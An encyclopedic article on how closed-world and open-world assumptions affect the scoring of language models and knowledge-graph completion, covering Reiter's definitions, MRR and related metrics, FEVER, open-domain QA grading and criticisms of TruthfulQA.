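# Open-world and closed-world assumptions in scoring the truthfulness of language models

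## What are the closed-world and open-world assumptions?

The closed-world assumption and the open-world assumption are two rules for handling a statement that is missing from a body of recorded facts. The closed-world assumption treats the statement as false, while the open-world assumption treats its truth as unknown. Both rules come from the logic of databases, where they got their names in the 1970s. They now matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers test the truthfulness of these models by comparing what they write with a reference. The reference may be an answer key, an encyclopedia, a database or a set of web search results, and it never covers everything a model might say. The designers of a benchmark (a standard test with a scoring rule) must therefore decide how to score a claim that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts.

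The laser physicist Donna Strickland was born in Guelph, Ontario (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Donna Strickland*). If a language model had made this true claim in September 2018, a grader checking Wikipedia's biographies would have found nothing to support it. Wikipedia had no page on Strickland until she won the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, as Zillman (2018) reported in *She Had a Nobel Prize—But Not a Wikipedia Page*. The page went up about an hour and a half after the announcement, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donna Strickland*.

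A closed-world grader would have marked the claim as an error in September and as correct once the new page gave Strickland's birthplace, although the claim was true both times. An open-world grader would have marked it as unknown in September. Each grader would have given the same mark that month to an invented claim, such as that she was born in Winnipeg, so the closed-world grader would have penalized the true claim and the open-world grader would have let the invented one pass.

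### Reiter's definitions

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter defined both assumptions for programs that answer questions by proving statements from stored facts. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described the open-world assumption as the ordinary practice of logic: an answer counts only if the program can prove it from the database. The closed-world assumption adds a rule about failure. If the program finds no proof of a simple positive statement about named things, it takes the negation of that statement as true. Writing DB for the database, P for a relation and c for the things it relates, the rule is:

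if DB does not prove P(c), assume not-P(c).

Reiter's example is a school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database holds four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Anyone reading the list and asked who does not teach B would answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the program returns an empty list, because no stored fact rules out that c or d teaches B. To get the expected answer, somebody would have to enter the negative facts too. There are twelve possible pairs of teacher and student, so this would take eight more entries. Under the closed-world assumption, the program infers all eight. In most databases the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, which was Reiter's practical reason for using the closed-world assumption.

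This saving depends on the closed-world assumption, which requires, in Reiter's words, that there be "no gaps in our knowledge" of the subject. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, the missing entry would still mean that a does not teach C.

Reiter also showed that the assumption can lead to contradictions. If a database holds only the fact that P is true of a or of b, the program can prove neither alternative, so it assumes that both are false, which contradicts the stored fact. This problem never arises in databases that contain only plain positive facts, but it can arise with prose references. For example, if a biography gives someone's birthplace as one of two towns, a strictly closed reading makes both towns wrong.

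Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper two decades later, called the two assumptions equally reasonable ways of interpreting a database. Which one is reasonable for a particular reference depends on how people made it.

### Timetables and encyclopedias

A train timetable suits a closed-world reading because the company that publishes it also decides which trains run and has every reason to list them all. If the timetable shows no direct Sunday train between two towns, there is none. Reiter made the same argument about airlines in *On Reasoning by Default*. Someone who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in a schedule concludes that none exists, and airlines design their schedules to be used this way. Listing every pair of cities without a flight would be impractical. But Reiter added that if the compilers did not know whether Air Canada flew directly from Vancouver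 to Chicago, a missing entry for that route would no longer justify concluding that there was no flight.

Wikipedia is written by volunteers, who choose their own subjects and reject those that don't meet the site's standard of notability. An editor had rejected a draft article on Strickland for this reason earlier in 2018. Her birthplace was missing from Wikipedia because of a judgment about her notability, so its absence was not evidence about whether she was born in Guelph.

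Her case was not unique. Wiki Education's *Help ensure women like Donna Strickland are represented on Wikipedia* (2018) reports that 12 of the 91 scientists who had won Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine since 2007, about 13%, had no Wikipedia biography until after their prize was announced. Coverage of less eminent scientists is presumably worse. It is also uneven, since fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies at the time were about women. A benchmark that scored claims as false because they were missing from Wikipedia would probably make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others.

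### Knowledge graphs

Much of the later research on the two assumptions concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples. A triple has a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object, as in (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock). The triples form a graph in which each person or thing is a point and each triple is a labelled arrow from subject to object.

Knowledge graphs store true statements and rarely false ones, so a missing arrow between two entities could mean that a statement is false or only that it wasn't recorded. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a graph with no "starred in" arrow from Nimoy to *Star Wars*. The closed-world assumption takes this to mean that Nimoy did not appear in the film, while the open-world assumption leaves it unknown, because the graph may list only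 the main actors.

The gaps can be very large. Nickel and colleagues report that place of birth was missing for 71% of the people in Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph that has since closed, even though Freebase's design made the attribute mandatory. The figure goes back to *Knowledge Base Completion via Search-Based Question Answering* (West, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014), which put the number of people in Freebase at roughly 3 million. Everyone has a birthplace, so Freebase was missing a true fact about some 2.1 million people. A closed-world grader using Freebase would have marked the correct birthplace of each of those people as false.

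Records were more complete for well-known people. Among the 100,000 people who came up most often, West and colleagues found that 13% had no recorded birthplace, but 77% still had no recorded parents. The damage from a closed-world reading therefore depends on which people and which facts a benchmark covers.

Neither assumption works well across a whole knowledge graph. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a small sample graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland only. The closed-world answer to whether Curie was an Australian citizen is "no", which is better than the open-world answer, "unknown". But the sample also omits her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so both would count as false under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, a graph that stores only positive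 facts can never give the answer "no". Researchers have therefore proposed intermediate rules, such as the local closed-world assumption, which counts absent facts as false only in those parts of a reference that people believe to be complete.

### Supported, refuted and unverified claims

A claim checked against a reference is supported if the reference confirms it, refuted if the reference contradicts it, and unverified if the reference does neither. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) used this division to build a dataset for automated fact-checking. They altered sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 claims. Annotators who did not know the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and recorded the evidence for the first two labels. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0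 is the level expected from chance.

These verdicts describe how a claim relates to the reference, not whether it is true. A claim that repeats a mistake in Wikipedia is supported but false. The verdict also depends on how thoroughly the checker searched. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), about 17% of FEVER's claims require more than one sentence of evidence, and for most of those claims the sentences are on different pages. A program that stops at the first relevant page will return "not enough info" for some claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes.

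A claim can differ from a recorded fact without being refuted by it. If a person's recorded birthplace is Guelph, the record refutes the claim that they were born in Winnipeg, because a person has only one birthplace. But a record of Polish citizenship does not refute the claim that someone is a French citizen, because a person can hold several citizenships.

Under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions, supported claims count as true and refuted claims as false. The two differ only on unverified claims, which closed-world scoring also counts as false. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for judging factual consistency, grouped the claims in FEVER in a similar way, treating supported claims as consistent and both refuted and unverified claims as inconsistent. This is reasonable for judging whether a given text supports a claim, but anyone who then reads "inconsistent" as "false" is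 making the closed-world assumption, perhaps without noticing.

### Why a claim may be unverified

The verdict "unverified" does not indicate why the reference did not settle a claim, even though the reason affects how likely the claim is to be true.

Some questions have answers that nobody knows. Presumably no record survives of what Marie Curie ate on the morning of her first lecture, so a larger encyclopedia would not help. Other questions have no definite answer. Razniewski and colleagues mention Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin was one, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count.

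In other cases, somebody knows the fact but the reference lacks it. Strickland and her family could have named Guelph at any time. Razniewski and colleagues trace these gaps to several causes. The sources behind a knowledge graph may be incomplete, or may exist only in print or on web pages with no links to them. Software that extracts facts from text misses some; on one popular test, the best systems they cite found only 75% of the facts. Human editors also run out of time. With a better reference, such claims would be classified as supported or refuted.

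A claim may also be plausibly false, meaning that it is probably false although no source contradicts it. Nickel and colleagues imagine a program that finds a claim on the web that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, while the knowledge graph is missing his true birthplace. Nothing in the graph contradicts the claim, but related facts, such as that Obama was US president, make it unlikely. Many claims that language models make up are probably of this type. For example, if a model says that an obscure engineer won a prize that never existed, no one will have published a denial.

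How often unverified claims are false depends heavily on where they come from. Freebase held over 450,000 actors and over 250,000 films, so there were more than 110 billion possible actor-film pairs. If each actor had appeared in ten films, only about one pair in 25,000 would be true. Someone who drew pairs at random could treat the unrecorded ones as false and almost never be wrong. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so much of what it writes about actors may be right whether or not Freebase contains it. The best argument for closed-world scoring is that true claims are rare, and this argument becomes weaker as models become more accurate.

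### Abstention, calibration, truthfulness and honesty

A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer because of uncertainty, for example by writing "I don't know". Abstention does not include refusals on safety grounds, such as declining to explain how to build a weapon.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. A model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are true. Measuring calibration requires judging whether the answers are true, which is harder when the reference has gaps. If the reference confirms only 60 of the 80 true answers, closed-world scoring puts the model's accuracy at 60%, and a well-calibrated model looks overconfident.

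A model's statement is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model believes, in whatever sense a model has beliefs. A model that repeats a common misconception it has picked up is therefore honest but untruthful. It can also be truthful but dishonest, if it states a truth that it believes to be false.

Every truthfulness benchmark has a rule, stated or not, for scoring unverified claims and another for scoring abstention, and the two rules interact. Suppose a benchmark uses Wikipedia's biographies as of September 2018 as its reference, and gives one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus one for an error. Under closed-world scoring, a model that correctly answers "Guelph" loses a point because the reference doesn't confirm the answer, so it would have done better to abstain. If the benchmark instead leaves unverified claims out of the score, "Guelph"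 and the false answer "Winnipeg" both earn nothing, so a model that invents a birthplace does exactly as well as one that abstains.

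## What happens to knowledge-graph scores when missing facts count as false?

Knowledge graphs have many gaps, so researchers build programs that predict the missing triples, a task known as knowledge graph completion. They usually score these programs by hiding some of the recorded facts and checking whether the program recovers them, while counting every other unrecorded prediction as false. This closed-world assumption fits the task badly because a program loses points for finding a true fact missing from the graph, even though finding such facts is the purpose of the task.

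### How link prediction works

Most completion benchmarks test link prediction. The designers split a graph's triples into a training set and a test set, and a model learns from the training set. Each test triple becomes a question with one entity blanked out, such as (?, is located in, Quebec). The model scores every entity in the graph on how plausible it is as the answer, and ranks the entities from most to least plausible. The evaluator looks up the rank of the entity that was blanked out.

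Many of these questions have several right answers. In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Moon, Kang and Ko (2026) trained a model called ComplEx on YAGO3-10, a graph of about 123,000 entities, and tested it on the Quebec question. The hidden answer, the town of Rosemère, ranked 146th, but the graph already listed 137 of the places above it as being in Quebec. Evaluators remove such known answers before computing the rank, which moves Rosemère up to 9th. Most published scores use this filtered rank.

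Filtering can only remove answers that the graph contains. Moon and colleagues found that seven of the eight places still ranked above Rosemère were also in Quebec. Without those seven, Rosemère ranks 2nd.

Researchers commonly use two formulas to turn ranks into a score. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1/rank over the test answers, so an answer in 1st place contributes 1, one in 2nd place 0.5 and one in 50th place 0.02. Hits@K is the share of test answers that appear among the first K. The two formulas can favor different models even when no facts are missing. In an example from Moon and colleagues, model A ranks three answers 1st, 2nd and 50th, and model B ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. Model A has the higher MRR (0.51 against 0.40), but model B has the higher Hits@5 (100% against 67%).

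The reciprocal rank for the Quebec question, as normally computed, is 1/9, or 0.11. It would have been 0.5 with a complete list of places in Quebec.

### The sports of the 1956 Olympics

Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) give a more extreme case in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*. They trained the BetaE model on FB15k-237, a popular benchmark drawn from Freebase, and asked it which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set held two answers, swimming and sailing. Each had a filtered rank of 5, so the MRR for the question was 0.20.

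The four entries above them were water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, all of which were at the Games. So were canoe sprint, in 7th place, and cycling, in 9th. Adding these six to the answer key makes eight test answers. Six of them now have a filtered rank of 1, canoe sprint has 3 and cycling has 4, which gives

MRR = (6 × 1 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 8 = 0.82.

Hits@1 goes from 0% to 75%. The model's predictions were the same throughout.

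The 0.82 is an average over all eight answers; for swimming and sailing alone, the MRR rises from 0.20 to 1. Yang and colleagues checked only the model's first 30 predictions, so any missing sport further down the list would lower the corrected figure. They chose the question to illustrate a problem, so it is not evidence of how large the error is on a typical question.

### Why better models barely score higher

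Yang and colleagues analyze the general problem using three numbers. N is the number of true answers to a question that the model did not see in training. β is the chance that any one of these answers is missing from the graph. ℓ, the model's strength, is the chance that it recognizes any one of them as true. They assume that the model sorts all entities into two groups, true and false, and orders each group at random. At first, they also assume that the model is equally good at recognizing recorded and missing answers.

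If N = 43 and β = 0.35, about 15 of the 43 true answers are missing from the graph on average, and the other 28 are in the test set. A perfect model ranks all 43 ahead of every false answer. When the evaluator ranks one test answer, filtering removes the other 27 from the list, but the 15 missing ones stay. The test answer is therefore equally likely to land anywhere from 1st to 16th, so the perfect model's average 1/rank is only about 0.21, out of a maximum of 1.

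For models of any strength, they derive the approximation

E(MRR) ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / (β(N + 1)),

where E(MRR) is the expected score and 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from summing the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. With the same N and β, a model of strength 0.7 has an expected MRR of 2.98/15.4, or 0.19. A perfect model has 3.33/15.4, or 0.22. (This is slightly above the 0.21 of the rough calculation because the number of missing answers varies from question to question.) If the graph had no gaps, MRR would be close to ℓ itself, and the same improvement would move it from about 0.7 to 1.

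The score flattens because a stronger model gives high scores to more of the test answers, which raises its MRR, but also to more of the missing answers, which then compete with the test answers for the top places. The two effects nearly cancel. The remaining gain grows with the logarithm of ℓ, so each doubling of strength adds the same small amount, here 0.045.

The approximation holds only when N is fairly large and neither β nor ℓ is small. In simulations, it was almost exact when at least 20% of answers were missing and ℓ was above 0.3. It does not apply to questions with a single answer, such as where someone was born, because no missing answers compete with the recorded one.

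### How a weaker model can come out ahead

MRR also varies by chance from one set of questions to another. If a real improvement raises the expected score by only a hundredth or so, the worse model can easily score higher by chance.

Asking more questions reduces this noise, but the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference in strength. For the values above and a 5% risk of picking the wrong model, Yang and colleagues give 1,140 questions for a difference of 0.05 and 28,500 for a difference of 0.01. These figures seem too low, because their formula gives about 1,860 and 46,500 with the values they state. The published numbers correspond to a risk of about 10%. On either set of figures, many benchmarks have too few questions to detect small differences reliably. YAGO3-10, for example, has 5,000 test triples, which make at most 10,000 questions.

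Adding more questions does not help if some models do better or worse on the missing facts than on the recorded ones. This could happen, for example, if the gaps in a graph cluster around entities that models have little training data about, so that models do badly on the missing facts. It could also happen if someone has already used one type of model to fill in the graph, because the facts still missing would be those that this type tends not to find.

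Writing ℓ₁ for the chance of recognizing a missing answer and ℓ₂ for the chance of recognizing a recorded one, the approximation becomes

E(MRR) ≈ (ℓ₂/ℓ₁) × [ln ℓ₁ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / (β(N + 1)).

Suppose, with N and β as before, that model A recognizes 73.5% of the recorded answers and 63.5% of the missing ones, while model B recognizes 66.5% of the recorded answers and 76.5% of the missing ones. Each recognizes 70% of all the true answers, so they are equally strong. But the expected MRR is 0.22 for model A and 0.17 for model B. Model A scores as well as a perfect model would, and model B loses points for recognizing true answers that the graph lacks. Because the gap is in the expected scores, a larger test would only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion that model A is stronger.

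### An experiment with artificial families

Testing this requires a graph with no missing facts, and no large real graph is known to be complete, so Yang and colleagues made one. They generated 20 family trees, merged them, and used a reasoning program to derive every other relationship from the parent-child links. The resulting graph had 6,004 entities, 23 relations and 192,532 facts. They then deleted 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% of the facts at random.

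Deleting 25% of the facts removed 53% of the answers that a complete test would have contained, because training used 70% of the remaining facts.

They trained 18 models of four types and scored them during training against both the complete and the incomplete answer key, using 500 questions with at least ten answers each. As predicted, scores on the incomplete key rose more and more slowly as the models improved, and the curves were flatter when more facts were missing. With 25% of facts deleted, several saved versions of one model also beat a version of another on the complete key but had a lower MRR on the incomplete one.

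A further test used the predictions of one ComplEx model to choose which facts to delete, so the gaps were no longer random. The other models' curves then differed more from one another, which fits the argument about correlation, although nobody could measure how strong the correlation was for each model.

Yang and colleagues accept that graphs like Freebase may behave differently from family trees, which follow strict rules. They also say that the two-pile model may be too idealized, since real models do not order each pile at random, and that correlations in practice may be more complicated than theirs. The mechanism seems hard to dispute because it follows from how filtered ranks work, but how much it distorts a published ranking depends on β, which is unknown for real graphs.

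### Scores that depend less on first place

Yang and colleagues attribute both problems to the heavy weight MRR gives to the top ranks. Dropping from 1st to 2nd lowers an answer's score by 0.5, while dropping from 100th to 101st lowers it by about 0.0001. A few missing answers at the top of the list can therefore lower a model's score a lot, especially if the model is good, because its test answers are also near the top.

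They suggest two gentler formulas. Log-MRR averages 1/log₂(rank + 1), and p-MRR averages 1/rank^p for some p between 0 and 1. For swimming and sailing, both in 5th place, MRR is 0.20, log-MRR is 0.39, and p-MRR with p = 0.25 is 0.67. On the family trees, these scores followed the models' true strength more closely, and the differences between types of model shrank. But they are also less sensitive to whether the first answer is right, which is often what users care about. They propose reporting the new scores alongside MRR and trusting a comparison more when the scores agree.

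Moon and colleagues generalize this idea in a scoring framework called PROBE, which raises the rank to an adjustable power, as p-MRR does, then rescales the result so that last place always earns zero. PROBE can also give extra weight to questions about rarely mentioned entities and relations. Moon and colleagues prove that, under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, the expected score responds more to true strength as the exponent gets smaller. They also repeated the family-tree experiment with ten versions of two models and 75% of the facts, and report that PROBE preserved the order of the models better than Hits@K or p-MRR.

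That evidence is fairly weak because it is a plot with no count of how many pairs changed places. The claimed advantage over p-MRR is also a little puzzling. With the same exponent and no popularity weights, PROBE is practically p-MRR on a different scale and would put the models in almost the same order. Any real advantage must come from the choice of exponent or from the weights. The proof also doesn't cover the case where some models predict the missing facts better than others. Somebody has to check whether the places listed above Rosemère are in Quebec, because no formula applied to ranks can determine that.

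### What human judges found

Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this kind of checking in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?* They wanted to know why completion models built on language models scored worse than embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each entity and relation from the graph's own triples. Language models had been trained on large amounts of text, which should have given them an advantage. One suspected cause was the scoring. When asked what England contains, a program based on a language model began with Lancashire, Suffolk and Sunderland. All three are correct, but the first answer to receive credit was Pontefract, in 14th place, because it was the first of the program's answers that the graph listed.

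Checking every possible answer could take 200 million judgments for 10,000 test triples and 10,000 entities, so they sampled test questions, took each model's first answer and had people decide whether it was correct. They call the share of correct first answers CR@1. It is the open-world counterpart of Hits@1, which counts a first answer as correct only if the graph contains it. The table gives both scores for some of the models on Wiki27K, a graph of 27,122 entities that they drew from Wikidata.

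| Model | Built on a language model? | Hits@1 (closed world) | CR@1 (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | No | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| TuckER | No | 18.3% | 33.0% |
| KG-BERT | Yes | 11.9% | 35.5% |
| LP-RP-RR | Yes | 13.8% | 38.0% |
| PKGC with definitions | Yes | 23.0% | 47.5% |

Under closed-world scoring, KG-BERT did worse than five of the six embedding models in the study, but according to the human judges it did better than all six. The CR@1 scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests samples of about 200 questions, so KG-BERT's 2.5-point lead over TuckER could be luck. Its 14-point lead over ConvE, which was ahead under closed-world scoring, is much too large to be luck.

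Lv and colleagues found that, on average, more than 30% of the first answers that closed-world scoring counted as wrong were right. The share varied widely between models. Based on the two columns of the table, it was roughly 6% for ConvE, 27% for KG-BERT and 32% for PKGC. Models with more knowledge from outside the graph lost more, so closed-world scoring can distort the ranking as well as lower the scores.

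PKGC is Lv and colleagues' own model, and it benefits from the evaluation method they recommend. But it also had the highest Hits@1, so the case for human judging does not depend on it. Their analysis supports the explanation that the extra knowledge came from text. PKGC was more accurate on test triples whose two entities were mentioned together in more Wikipedia sentences, while the accuracy of ConvE and TuckER stayed level or fell slightly.

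### Random falsehoods and hard ones

Lv and colleagues also examined triple classification, where the closed-world assumption did far less harm. In this task, a model must decide whether a complete triple is true. The test needs some false triples, which designers usually make by replacing one entity in a true triple and assuming that the result is false. In Lv and colleagues' data, this assumption was wrong only about 5% of the time, and most models' scores hardly changed when people corrected the labels.

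Random replacements produce false triples that are too easy to spot. *CoDEx* (2020) found that good models could identify them almost trivially, so its benchmark pairs true triples with false ones that a model scored as plausible and people then checked. In *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020) tested a model called DistMult on YAGO3-10. It classified 94.9% of triples correctly when the false ones were random replacements, but only 45.5% when they were high-scoring triples with an entity of the wrong type, such as a city in place of a person.

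They then built a test set, YAGO3-TC, from two models' highest-scoring predictions. For each of 1,000 test triples, they took each model's top ten subjects and top ten objects, which gave 28,364 distinct triples. They automatically labelled some of these false, for example when a relation allows only one answer and the graph already has it. This is a local use of the closed-world assumption. Crowd workers checked the rest against Wikipedia and Google. To test the workers' accuracy, the researchers included 100 facts already known to be true, and the workers accepted 96.

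Only 2,976 of the triples, about 10%, were true, so a closed-world reading would have been right about most of these plausible-looking model predictions. The ranking of models still changed. TuckER had been the least accurate of three models on random falsehoods, at 75.4%, but was the most accurate on YAGO3-TC, at 63.3%, compared with 29.4% for DistMult and 27.0% for RotatE. All three scored well below the 89.5% that a program would have scored by calling every triple false. Only 14.4% of the triples that TuckER classified as true were actually true.

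Ranking scores can mislead even when no facts are missing, because a model can rank the right answers near the top of a list without reliably separating them from the wrong ones below. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested the models on two small graphs, Kinship and Nations, that contain all the true facts. The models had an MRR of around 0.8 and a Hits@10 of 100%, but they were often poor at separating true triples from plausible false ones. On Kinship, only a quarter of the triples that TuckER accepted were true.

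### False, or just not settled?

Both kinds of test described so far put every triple into one of two classes. *Are Missing Links Predictable?* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced InferWiki, a benchmark drawn from Wikidata that labels each test triple as positive, negative or unknown. Its closed-world test counts unknown triples as negative, while its open-world test requires the model to tell all three classes apart.

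They first mined Wikidata for rules, such as that a father's spouse is usually the child's mother, then used them to choose test triples related to facts in the training set. In one negative example, the training data include the facts that Renzo is Roberto's sibling and that Renzo was born in Rome. By the rules, Roberto was probably born in Rome too, which conflicts with the test claim that he was born somewhere else. In an unknown example, the test claim is that a woman named Mary worked in London, and the training data neither support nor contradict it.

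InferWiki uses "unknown" more narrowly than is usual in this subject. All of its unknown triples are false, but the training facts don't show that they are. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model recognizes that it lacks enough evidence to judge a claim, but not how often closed-world scoring penalizes a true claim.

On the larger version of InferWiki, five models classified between 81% and 88% of triples correctly under the closed-world test, compared with almost 100% on older benchmarks with random falsehoods. The models had more trouble telling unknown triples from negative ones, and Yang and colleagues cite InferWiki as evidence that current models lack this ability. People also found the distinction difficult. When annotators rechecked 300 triples, they agreed with the original label 84.3% of the time. In a follow-up on the disagreements, they preferred "unknown" in 85% of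 cases, whereas the original labels tended to be positive or negative.

The benchmark's design may explain some of the models' difficulty. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) points out that InferWiki puts the premises of its chosen rules in the training set and all the conclusions in the test set. The training set therefore never contains a rule's premises and conclusion together, so a model has little chance to learn the rule.

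### Confidence scores

Missing facts also affect calibration. In *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction*, Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020) measured the calibration of four embedding models under both assumptions. The models predicted which relation connects two given entities, and the researchers sorted these predictions into ten groups by confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between a group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

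Raw confidence scores were often poor, but standard methods can adjust them after training, and these methods worked very well under the closed-world assumption. On a version of Freebase's data, the best all-round method reduced the error to between 0.018 and 0.031, depending on the model.

The open-world test used only predictions that were absent from the graph and that a model had made with at least 80% confidence. Five crowd workers judged each of 1,152 such triples, citing Wikidata or Wikipedia for their answers. After the same adjustment, the overall error was 0.296, about ten times as large. Predictions with a stated confidence of 80% or more were right only 55% of the time.

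Safavi and colleagues offer several explanations. The adjustment had been trained on examples in which every absent triple counted as false. Every question in the closed-world test has at least one right answer, but an open-world question may have none left to find. Some relations also require knowledge that the graph doesn't contain. One model confidently predicted that the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto was the architect of a video game.

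The 55% figure probably understates how often the models were right at that level of confidence, because the sample left out every confident prediction that the graph confirmed. Even so, more than half of the sampled predictions were true, although all of them count as errors under the closed-world assumption.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the choice of false examples can reverse a calibration result. The models looked underconfident when tested against automatically generated falsehoods, but the same types of model were overconfident when tested against the human labels in YAGO3-TC.

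## How do question-and-answer benchmarks treat answers outside the key and questions nobody can answer?

Question-and-answer benchmarks can penalize a correct answer that is missing from the answer key, just as knowledge-graph benchmarks can penalize a true prediction that is missing from the graph. The key lists one or a few accepted answers to each question, and a grader that marks every other answer wrong is making the closed-world assumption. For example, one question in NQ-Open, a popular set of factual questions, is what Beijing used to be called. The key lists "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct, so a model that answers "Jicheng" gets no credit.

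### Right answers missing from the key

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much credit models lose in this way. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open and collected answers from 12 systems. The standard grading program accepted an answer only if it matched an entry in the key word for word, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. Two of the researchers also judged every answer, using a search engine, without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was in the key. They disagreed on 14% of the answers, and a third person decided those.

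| System | Matched the key | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered from memory, while DPR and EMDR² searched Wikipedia first. Human grading raised the accuracy of all 12 systems, by 24 percentage points on average, but so unevenly that the ranking changed. InstructGPT with examples scored second worst when answers were matched against the key, where EMDR² scored best, but human grading put InstructGPT with examples first. A second study, *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), also found that the two methods ranked systems differently. GPT-3.5 came last of five systems by matching but third by human grading.

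Much of the lost credit came from differences in wording rather than missing facts. Kamalloo and colleagues found that more than half of the correct answers that failed to match the key meant the same as an entry in it. A model might write "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the key had "1995". The 64 example questions and answers given to InstructGPT came from the benchmark's training set and presumably showed it the expected style. They almost tripled its matching score but added only 4.4 points to its score from human judges.

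Later benchmarks mostly use a language model as the grader. It can recognize reworded answers, but it also makes mistakes. When InstructGPT graded the answers it had given without being shown examples, it accepted 30 that people had rejected, while GPT-4 as the grader accepted nine. Many of the rejected answers were long statements with details that no source supported.

### TruthfulQA's standard of truth

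*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) judges answers against the world and uses the key only as an aid. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. A claim counts as true if it "describes the literal truth about the real ...". Claims that are true only within a belief system or tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false.

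This rule treats some unsupported beliefs as false. That is probably safer here than for an obscure person's birthplace, because people have looked into most well-known myths, so there is usually a source that contradicts them.

Human evaluators gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a preset truth score between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues say this score can be read as the probability that the statement is true. "Mostly true" scored 0.9 and "mixed true/false" 0.1, and answers with at least 0.5 counted as truthful. About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer, and another 19% were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense, which needed no source. The evaluators looked for other sources for the remaining 1% or so. No label covered factual claims that the sources leave open, but with so few answers outside the key, this gap can't have affected the results much.

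TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore get full marks for truth, even if the model could have given the right answer, and a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. For this reason, TruthfulQA separately scores informativeness, which is how far an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "I have no comment" gets 0.1 for informativeness on an answerable question and the full 1.0 on a question nobody could answer, such as who won the 2032 US presidential election.

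The results show why the second score was necessary. With an ordinary prompt, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 20.4% of questions. With instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, it was truthful on 58.1%. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so nearly all of the improvement came from uninformative answers. The smallest version of another model, UnifiedQA, was truthful on 58.0% of questions, but only 8.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% for a human participant.

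### What later work found about TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is still a standard test in 2026, although researchers have found several problems with it. Lin and colleagues, who created it, estimated that 2–6% of their evaluations were open to disagreement, and they revised 43 questions after outside checks. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report that TruthfulQA contains incorrect reference answers and that models now do well on it because it is in their training data.

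Some answers were right when Lin and colleagues wrote them but are now out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web for current answers in July 2025. About a fifth of TruthfulQA's questions were time-sensitive in this way, and the key differed from the answer they found on 37% of those, or about 59 questions (7% of the benchmark). The true number may be lower, because only about 90% of the answers their search program found were accurate in a manual check. Eight models each gave the current answer but were marked wrong on 8% to 23% of the time-sensitive questions.

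Many people use TruthfulQA in a multiple-choice form, where a model can't give an answer outside the key. But the wording of the options can reveal which one is right. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. Lin and colleagues responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer to each question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then found that a simple classifier could pick the true answer in this version with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance, also without using the questions. It used six features of the text, including length and hedging, and the number of negations mattered most. They have released a smaller version, with 476 of the 790 pairs, in which these features are almost no help in identifying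 the true answer.

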